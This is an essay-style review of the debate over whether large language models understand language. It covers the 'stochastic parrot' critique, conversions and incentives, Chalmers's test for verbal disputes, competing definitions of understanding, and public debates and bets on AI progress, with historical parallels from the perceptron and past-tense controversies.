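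Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject the idea that critics should change their minds when models become more capable. They also reject using the parrot metaphor merely to counter hype. In their view, both responses miss the question of "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Their argument about cost is sound, since a machine that works well can still displace badly paid workers. But they also contrast statistical pattern-matching with the "iterative, grounded processes that constitute thinking". That is partly a claim about how models work, so it should be open to revision based on evidence about how reasoning models work through a problem.

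Other writers think critics have refused to update for too long. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) holds that the phrase "stochastic parrot" described models that had only been pretrained, and that today's models are nothing like them. A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, complains that people keep using the critique after its specific claims have failed. The complaint is fair against those who repeat the claims about arithmetic or recombination, but not against Salvaggio, whose criticisms don't depend on either.

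### People who became more sceptical

It is hard to find anyone who first held that language models understand and later denied it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2025 criticism of language models was not such a reversal, because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* had not claimed that predicting text was enough. The essay argued that general methods that use more computing power win in the end, and many people cited it in support of scaling up language models. Some of his admirers were disappointed when he said in a September 2025 interview that these models imitate people and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

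Gautam Agarwal's change of mind was smaller but is better documented. Agarwal, a neuroscience professor who attended Bender's 2024 lecture, told The Student Life that he had learned to be "much more careful" about using such tools and about how eagerly he promoted them to his students. An argument, rather than a new experiment, changed his mind about using and promoting them. Gebru describes a similar change in her view of the industry. The subtitle of her book calls her a tech idealist whom the rise of AI radicalised.

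### Which evidence persuaded people

The table groups the changes by the reason each person gave.

| Reason given | Who gave it | What they changed their mind about |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a model on problems they knew well | Potts, Callison-Burch, Lupsasca, Strominger | What models can do, and how useful they are |
| The general run of successes | Hofstadter, Mooney, Linzen | How well the method works; for Hofstadter, also how close machines are to thought |
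| A comparison between networks and brains | Hinton | When machines will overtake people |
| A benchmark | Chollet | Whether models can adapt to new tasks |
| Research on a network's internal workings | Ng | Whether models understand |
| A proof of an open problem | Marcus, in part | What AI can achieve with help |
| A lecture | Agarwal | How far to trust and promote the tools |

Four of these twelve people cited their own use of a model, the most common reason for changing their minds. Each gave the model work that they knew how to judge, and Potts and Strominger expected it to fail. The ELIZA effect makes personal impressions an unreliable guide, but a logic answer or a formula for gluons is right or wrong however the conversation feels. Strominger's sense that the model was a creative partner is the kind of impression the ELIZA effect can produce, and he discounted it himself.

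Evidence from inside the networks bears most directly on understanding, but it persuaded only Ng. One reason may be that reading a circuit diagram takes more expertise than recognizing a correct answer. Another possible reason is that the most detailed studies date from 2025 or later, when many researchers had already taken sides.

Twelve people are too few to support conclusions about the field, and they aren't a random sample. Journalists look for conversions and rarely interview someone who has held the same view since 2019. The people in Quanta Magazine's history were recalling events up to eight years old, and knowing how things turned out can make an earlier doubt seem firmer than it was. In the 2022 survey, researchers who closely followed the debate overestimated support for scaling by 30 percentage points, which shows how misleading prominent voices can be.

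### Careers, employers and politics

Some of these people had something to gain from their views. Linzen told Quanta Magazine that it is confusing to pretend to have a scientific conversation when some participants "have a stake in a company that's potentially worth $50 billion". Lupsasca works for OpenAI, and an OpenAI vice president co-wrote the gluon paper. Sébastien Bubeck, who debated Bender at the event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, when he saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. He later joined OpenAI.

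Sceptics have interests too. Bender and Hanna wrote a book called *The AI Con*, Gebru runs an institute she founded after losing her job at Google, and LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models will not be enough.

Given the order of events, interests poorly explain how these people first came to their views. By his own account, Lupsasca became convinced in August 2025 and joined OpenAI in October. Potts conceded in front of his group when GPT-3 was still a curiosity that few people could use. Bender published the octopus argument five years before her book, and Gebru was worried about large models while Google was still paying her. Interests may better explain why people keep a view, or whose view the public hears, since a company that recruits enthusiasts will end up with employees who have stories about changing their minds.

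Taking sides also had social consequences. Kalika Bali, of Microsoft Research India, told Quanta Magazine that NLP researchers organised themselves for and against the parrot paper, and that she left Twitter because it was stressful to watch people she respected fight. Dugan says that a doctoral student who wanted to do lasting work more or less had to pick a side. Bender told Salvaggio that the metaphor had become a test of allegiance for reasons "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed. A critic who has been abused for years over one phrase has a reason not to concede even a narrow technical point about it in public, because the abusers would treat that as a victory.

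## Which disagreements are about the word "understanding"

Andrew Ng and Emily Bender could both accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and still disagree about whether language models understand anything. In that case, they might be disagreeing only about the word "understand". The philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises *wholly* because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example is a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Nobody disagrees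 about where the man and the squirrel were.

### Banning the word

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and ask the parties what they still disagree about. People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is about facts. If the argument is over whether Pluto is a planet, the parties may agree about everything astronomers have measured once they drop the word "planet".

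When two people define a word differently, they can give each definition its own label. Suppose one person defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). They may still have a real disagreement about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they agree about everything concerning freedom₁ and freedom₂, their dispute was only about the word "freedom".

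The test has an exception for words so basic that no simpler ones can replace them. Two people could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. Chalmers thinks this would still be a real disagreement, and calls such disputes "bedrock". Daniel Dennett thought nothing would be left to disagree about.

A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (2021) also warns that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing the participants of arguing about nothing.

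### The parrot claims without the disputed words

Without the words "parrot" and "pattern", the recombination claim becomes a question about performance, namely whether a model can follow new rules when the statistics of word sequences favour a wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues' translation tests showed that some models can. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful claim, that models interpolate, meaning they do well on tasks similar to their training examples but are unreliable on very different ones.

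This claim is testable only if its defenders say how to measure closeness, and an obvious measure fails. That measure describes each example by a list of numbers and counts a new example as close if each of its numbers lies between the smallest and largest corresponding values in the training data. With 1,000 training examples and independent numbers, each number has a 99.8% chance of falling within its range, so an example described by 1,000 numbers will count as close only about 14% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14). A comment in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* makes the general point that in spaces with very many dimensions, almost every new input counts as extrapolation.

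The dispute about meaning is partly verbal. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, but "meaning" can also refer to a word's role among other concepts. Christopher Manning could grant that text gives only indirect access to meaning in the first sense, and Bender could grant that a model learns a good deal about meaning in the second. They would still disagree about how much meaning in the first sense a system can recover from text. They would also need a theory of what makes a word refer to a thing, and Millière and Buckner point out that the choice of theory determines which evidence is relevant. If Kripke's chain-of-use account is right, the origin of the model's words matters more than its test scores.

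"World model" is even more ambiguous. Othello-GPT meets Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, but a stronger one also requires the system to run through possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, which is unsurprising because it was trained to predict moves rather than to win. But in 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess network looks several moves ahead. People who use different definitions can therefore agree about every finding on Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

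Millière and Buckner think potential verbal disputes also muddle the debate about reasoning. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that people draw an inference only if they take their premises to support the conclusion. On that account, a system without beliefs can't reason, no matter what it proves. Nicholas Shea offers a less demanding distinction, between steps that depend on specific content and steps that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while getting from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are about. Researchers can test whether a network has procedures that work regardless of content.

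In 2025, Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a network to give the value of a variable in short programs with chains of assignments, such as *a* = 7, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*. The network first learned shallow shortcuts and later a general method that worked for any names and values. In ordinary language models, another group found a general circuit for syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), but what the models had learned about the subject could override it. Many people show the same weakness when they accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although the argument is invalid.

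The factual question about communicative intent is whether a model adjusts its wording to suit what its reader knows. If it does, and people who think intending requires consciousness still deny that it has intentions, the remaining disagreement is what Chalmers calls a bedrock dispute.

| Claim | Factual question that remains | What was definitional | Unsettled theory it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
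| Models only recombine text | Can they follow new rules that run against word statistics? | Whether following an abstract rule counts as recombination | How to measure a task's distance from the training data |
| They have no access to meaning | How much can they learn from text about what words refer to? | Whether meaning must involve something outside language | What makes a word refer |
| They have no world model | Which representations do they use, and how consistent are these? | How much a representation must do to earn the name | What makes an internal state *about* something |
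| They can't reason | Do they solve new problems by general procedures? | Whether a reasoner must endorse its own steps | What it takes to have a belief |
| They have no communicative intent | Do they choose words to suit what the reader knows? | Whether a state with that function is an intention | Whether intending requires consciousness |

### Four definitions of understanding

People who say that a model does or doesn't understand something usually mean that it has or lacks an ability, a type of internal mechanism, a connection to the world or a felt experience.

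*Understanding Understanding* (2024) turns the ability definition into a test. The examiner chooses a range of questions. To pass, the test-taker needs a passing average and must almost never give a ridiculous answer. The examiner can't ask every question, so they ask a random sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, the examiner needs about 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Asking for explanations can reduce that number, since a good explanation of one answer also covers many similar questions.

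The mechanism definition also requires a system to produce its answers in the right way, for example by applying a principle instead of looking them up in a list. Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding fall under this definition. The third definition, which is close to Harnad's and to Bender and Koller's, requires a system to connect its words to the things they are about. The fourth requires an experience of grasping something. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* combines parts of the last two, because it ties human understanding to a body, emotion and social life. Infants, for example, learn through touch, movement and imitation before they reason about anything abstract.

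The philosopher Ned Block described a hard case for the ability definition in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and finds its next reply by looking up what the user has typed so far. It would talk as well as a person, but the only intelligence it showed would be that of the people who wrote the replies. Nobody could build it, because even 100-turn conversations with only ten sensible options at each turn would require storing 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle to show that good answers don't *guarantee* intelligence.

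Language models are not machines of this kind because, as Millière and Buckner note, they can memorise only a limited amount. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters could hold about 1.5 trillion bits. That is about a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, whereas recording the result of one coin toss takes a full bit.

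A person who recites a proof is a hard case for definitions of understanding based on reference or on a feeling of understanding. Suppose a student has memorised Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies any list of primes together, adds 1 and shows that no prime on the list divides the result. The student may say that the result must be a new prime. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 × 509. The student's word "prime" refers to primes, and the student may sincerely feel that the proof makes sense, but even together these are not enough for understanding the proof.

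| Case | Ability | Internal mechanism | Connection to the world | Felt experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes | No | Only through the people who wrote its replies | Presumably not |
| A model that explains a concept and misapplies it | In part | In part, if explaining and applying use different mechanisms | The mistake doesn't settle it | The mistake doesn't settle it |
| A student who recites a proof | No, as a follow-up question shows | No | Yes | Perhaps, but mistakenly |

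In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (preprint 2022, journal publication 2023), Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be more than one way to understand. People rely on concepts that capture causes and work from little data, while language models draw on correlations in enormous amounts of text. These correlations can be misleading. BERT scored nearly as well as people on a test of arguments, but researchers found that it relied on cues such as the word "not", and its score fell to chance when they removed those cues. Mitchell and Krakauer still allow that large statistical models might have their own mode of understanding, suited to problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge.

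*Understanding Understanding* notes that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or say how to test for it. Chalmers would probably not object, because he thinks that most philosophical terms have several useful, closely related meanings and that it matters little which one the word is used for. But unless someone says what each mode allows a system to do, "a different mode of understanding" can describe any success or failure.

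### A claim of general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They argue that we infer other people's understanding from how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

A university article by Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in one Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had reached the first two. The proofs of that autumn have since supported a case for the third in mathematics, though the Riemann proof also took months of expert guidance.

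Chen and colleagues also accuse their critics of responding to each success by predicting failure on tasks just beyond what models can do. The charge applies to critics who said that models could not do arithmetic and then said that they could not plan, but not to critics who have always asked the same question about mechanism.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the example of a look-up table to argue that good output is not enough to show intelligence. He denies that it is biased to judge people and machines differently. A shopper can safely judge at a glance that a fruit in a grocery store was grown, but should look more closely after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer affects what we can infer from it. But he also says that language models *prove*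 that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, as the look-up table would have to be. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument is better understood as a reason to examine how the models produce their answers.

In the same discussion, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement anthropocentric, although their original definition was already based on what humans can do.

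Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Earlier definitions, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007, required an agent to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. Without the term "AGI", a factual dispute would remain about how reliable models are in unfamiliar situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while models answered confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated problems that mostly recombined existing techniques, but the proofs of October and November went far beyond that.

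Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argues that only the human mind is a black box. He sees no need to credit language models with understanding, because people built them and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. To establish general intelligence, he wants evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. But every physical machine has a mechanism that accounts for its behaviour, so no machine whose mechanism we knew could meet this standard. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained their behaviour. Vannacci also treats the training objective as an explanation of what the trained network does, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

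The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to asking whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and argues that current AI therefore has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

Bender's objection is moral. Chen and colleagues had cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't require movement. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) listed this example as a new case of an old argument. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas had compared language models to deafblind people. Bender argues that such comparisons dehumanise disabled people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human.

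Chen and colleagues didn't say that Hawking resembled a chatbot, and they could meet Bender's objection by dropping the example. Their point about movement doesn't depend on him, since they also mention an alien that communicates by radio. Hawking is also poor evidence for their conclusion. As Will Conner notes on Daily Nous, he was an embodied person who pursued his own goals. His life shows that a person can lose most movement and remain brilliant, but not that a mind can develop without a body.

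### Moving the goalposts and defining the question away

Defenders of AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a test once a machine has passed it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of moving them in the other direction, by making the test easier to pass. A related complaint is that someone has defined the question away by choosing a definition under which no evidence could change the answer.

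Changing a test can be legitimate. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, on his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis for devising new tests of language models. He argues that scientists shouldn't commit permanently to a single benchmark for an empirical question, because they need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. Tomer Ullman's transparent popcorn bag was a more sensitive test of this kind.

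A change is a fair refinement if its author admits that the earlier prediction failed, gives a reason for the new test that would have been good before the result was known, and says what result would count against the new claim. The same standard must apply to people. François Chollet's response to o3 does well by these criteria, because he conceded the point and models could pass the harder puzzles that followed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' demand for reliability also does well, because it predates today's models and researchers can measure it. Their slogan that statistical approximation is not intelligence does badly, because they name no result that would count against it.

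Vannacci's standard settles the question in the sceptics' favour by definition, but enthusiasts can do the same in theirs. Chen and colleagues hold that a model has a world model if it can say what would happen if circumstances differed. Under that definition, a sceptic who asks whether a model contains an internal representation of the world is told yes without anyone having looked for one.

Bender and Koller's case is harder to judge. They published their definition of meaning before the results that people cite against them, so they didn't invent it to escape those results. A philosophical thesis can be legitimate even if no experiment could refute it. But someone does evade the evidence if they use the definition to predict that models will fail at a task and then, after the models succeed, reply that the definition was never about performance.

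### Choosing a definition for its consequences

Some disputes about words are worth having. Chalmers notes that whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people respond to it, even if they agree about what happened. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for the question of what a word ought to mean, given the effects of how people use it.

There is a case for using "understand" sparingly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that overestimating models can lead people to misplace trust, responsibility and authority. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. People who hear that a chatbot understands them may conclude that it also cares about them. But strict usage has risks too, because someone who hears that a model understands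 nothing about computer security may not prepare for an attack it could carry out.

The consequences of using a word a certain way can justify a rule about its use, but not a belief about what a machine can do. A regulator could ban "understands" from advertisements for chatbots without taking any position on how they work. Discouraging misplaced trust may be a good reason to adopt a strict definition of "understands," but we can't infer from that definition that a model gets diagnoses wrong.

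One definition probably could not serve both trust and responsibility, either. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs to know how often the model is wrong about similar patients and how it handles unusual ones, so ability and mechanism matter most. Legal responsibility may not depend on either. The Canadian tribunal could hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake about fares without deciding whether the chatbot understood them. Felt experience matters more to the question of whether people owe anything to the model itself.

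## How the field has tried to settle the question

People who agree on what "understand" means still need a way to find out whether a model understands. Since 2022, opponents in the parrot dispute have debated in public and bet money on future models. Rival groups of consciousness researchers have gone further and designed experiments together.

### Two public debates

In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. Yann LeCun, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that they do, against David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan.

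Because the question was whether models need senses to understand, a single system that understood something without them would have refuted LeCun's side. Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, began by asking whether people need senses to think. Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the mind comes through the senses, but two centuries earlier Ibn Sina had imagined a man floating in empty air with no sensations, who would still know that he existed. Lupyan, with Molly Lewis and Martin Zettersten, had found in 2019 that word statistics in text carry information about what animals look like. Lake had set out his criteria in an article with the psychologist Gregory Murphy, which listed things that people's word meanings allow them to do, such as describing a scene in front of them or choosing words to suit their own goals.

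The speakers therefore had the basis for a test, but they could not run it in a debate, and the technology was already changing. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-4, which could take images as well as text. Models that describe pictures meet one of Lake's conditions, but his side can claim them as confirmation because developers met it by adding a kind of sensory input.

In March 2025, Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck debated at the Computer History Museum whether chatbots understand. According to the museum, Bender called understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said that the data for checking it must not be hidden. Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that the only way to judge it is to talk to a system and probe its depth. Bender could reply that people came to overrate ELIZA by talking to it. They agreed that benchmarks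 don't show understanding, so the field's most common kind of evidence could not have settled their disagreement. The museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) invited the audience to vote on the winner, but a vote measures how persuasive the speakers were.

Bubeck made one testable prediction, that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough by a language model until they fully grasped it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released in November 2026 counts against this. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof although hardly anyone could yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

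### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would master composition, which means combining the parts of a scene as a description specifies. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Vitor thought such mistakes showed that the generators lacked "an actual internal world model", and he saw the same failure in language models.

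Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet about image models. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten tries at each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data, offered to grade the pictures. Its graders accepted the pictures for one prompt out of five, partly because a red basketball looked orange and the bell on a llama's tail looked like a globe. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 Surge gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Late that year *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer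 model four, while Alexander gave the same model three. On the agreed date GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Branwen ruled that Alexander had won.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the ruling but denied that the model had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row to draw a line of five characters that included a one-armed person and a bear with three heads. Alexander had reported a similar failure on a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

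The bet's terms were lenient. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five prompts. An unreliable model could therefore have won, though GPT-4o did far better than that. When models were still failing the prompts, Chen asked in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* how well the prompts measured understanding.

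The bet settled the question as its terms defined it, but Vitor's original claim was about an internal world model, and five pictures can't show whether GPT-4o has one. Alexander thinks it is a mistake to separate pattern matching from "real understanding", which he sees as just matching patterns as deep as those people can match. Marcus offered him a new bet that failures like the three-headed bear would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

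### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had already made a more ambitious bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. They range from following the plot of a new film, which an ordinary adult can do, to writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery, which almost no one can. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel that both men accept will decide the result.

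The odds are better evidence of Brundage's beliefs than of Marcus's. Brundage breaks even only if AI has about a 91% chance (10 in 11) of succeeding, so the bet is a good one for Marcus even if he thinks success is quite likely. A note added to the terms warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) makes the related objection that Marcus's public statements suggest AI does nothing like thinking, while the bet is about whether it will write Pulitzer-quality books. Marcus could still win even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026.

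Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chances of winning at 83% in January 2025. At the end of that year, Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counted at most four tasks that AI had completed, and perhaps none. *2025 in AI predictions* separately judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. Since then, AI has come closest to passing the task of converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage had narrowed that task after complaints about its wording, so AI must now convert 20 papers out of 20, using only results that build on existing libraries. The bet is still undecided. If the judges decide that the books and screenplays aren't good enough, AI will have to pass all eight other tasks.

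### A mathematician concedes early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. Litt would judge the quality. His opponent, the entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu, staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, the bet made financial sense for Litt only if he thought Besiroglu's chance of winning was below 25%.

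By February 2026, Daniel Litt expected to lose his bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, soon after OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics. Nobody had yet published an AI-written paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, but he thought it would happen very soon.

In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the professor explains that he was wrong about both the speed of progress and what success would mean. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge. He conceded the bet, although the test he had agreed to no longer measured quite what he had intended.

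### Experiments designed by opponents

Consciousness researchers have tried a more demanding procedure called adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and say beforehand which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate consortium used this procedure to test two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expected to find the relevant activity towards the back of the brain.

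Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan for their experiment before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. They showed people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will respond briefly when a picture appears and again when it vanishes, since both events change what the person is conscious of. The rival theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay synchronised for as long as the picture is visible.

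*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the outcome in *Nature*. Leading supporters of both theories helped write it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises the results from 256 participants. The prefrontal cortex did not respond as predicted when the picture vanished. Insensitive equipment can't explain this, because the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. The back of the brain did not stay synchronised either. The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data.

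Neither side gave up its theory. In September 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. But the experiment tested predictions that the theories' supporters had committed to, and two of them failed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the theories on monkeys and mice.

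Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on whether language models understand. One obstacle is that each theory of consciousness predicts something specific about the brain, while Bender and Koller predicted only that a model would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, without saying which.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has adopted several of the same safeguards for a narrower question. It tests AI on research problems that people have solved but not published. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that companies had to provide access and transparency to take part in the second round. The best model in that round solved six or seven problems out of ten, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the next round,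 held in October. Five systems got one attempt at each problem, and about 30 referees scored the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof could be marked as correct but unreadable.

### How the perceptron dispute ended

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections have strict limits.

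The simplest example is a network that should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. It gives the inputs weights *a* and *b*, adds the weights of whichever inputs are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the network wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. An extra layer solves the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train one.

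The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), disputed the usual story that this proof stopped research on neural networks for over a decade. Rosenblatt and others already knew that single layers were limited and hoped that more layers would help. Minsky and Papert's view that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile" was an intuition, not a proof. Some of the main groups had already turned to other work, the US defence department's research agency was funding AI based on symbols and rules, and Rosenblatt died in 1971.

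Evidence settled the narrow question about single layers, on which there was little disagreement, but debate on the wider question ended because of funding and careers. New evidence helped to reopen it in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with more layers, and a new generation took up the subject. But Minsky and Papert argued in the expanded 1988 edition of their book that little of significance had changed.

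### The English past tense

Rumelhart and James McClelland started another dispute in 1986 with a network that produced the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "went" correctly, later say "goed" and then return to "went". The usual explanation was that they memorise some verbs and then learn a rule, "add -ed", which they first apply too widely. The network went through similar stages although nobody had given it a rule.

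Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the stages came from the training schedule. The network first learned ten verbs, 20% of them regular, and then 420 verbs, 80% of them regular. It began to make its "goed" mistakes just after this jump, and nothing similar happens in the speech children hear. The network also produced strange forms, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

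The two camps exchanged papers for decades. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network learns the past tense almost perfectly and avoids most of the faults that Pinker and Prince had found. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues tested such networks on invented verbs. Networks that differed only in their random starting values gave noticeably different answers, and those answers didn't match people's well. It is now clear that a network can learn the past tense without an explicit rule, but better networks alone can't establish whether children learn it that way.

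Most researchers moved on to other topics, but neither money nor a change of generation ended this dispute, and some of the next generation took it up. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus, who was Pinker's student, traces his complaint about composition in image generators to Pinker's work and to a critique of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had published almost 35 years earlier.

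### When a procedure moves someone

Few of these procedures made anyone concede anything. The ones that did had most of the features in the table.

| Procedure | Prediction fixed in advance | Agreed measure | Access to what the dispute requires | Same claim at issue | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU debate | No | No | Not at issue | Partly | Clearer positions |
| Bender and Bubeck | No | No | Bender objected to hidden data | No | An audience vote |
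| Alexander's bet | Yes | Yes | No training data | Only the five prompts | Alexander withdrew his early claim; Marcus later accepted that he had won |
| Marcus and Brundage | Yes | Yes, with a panel | Enough to try the tasks | In part | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Litt and Besiroglu | Yes | Litt's judgement | Yes, since anyone can check a proof | Yes, at first | Litt conceded |
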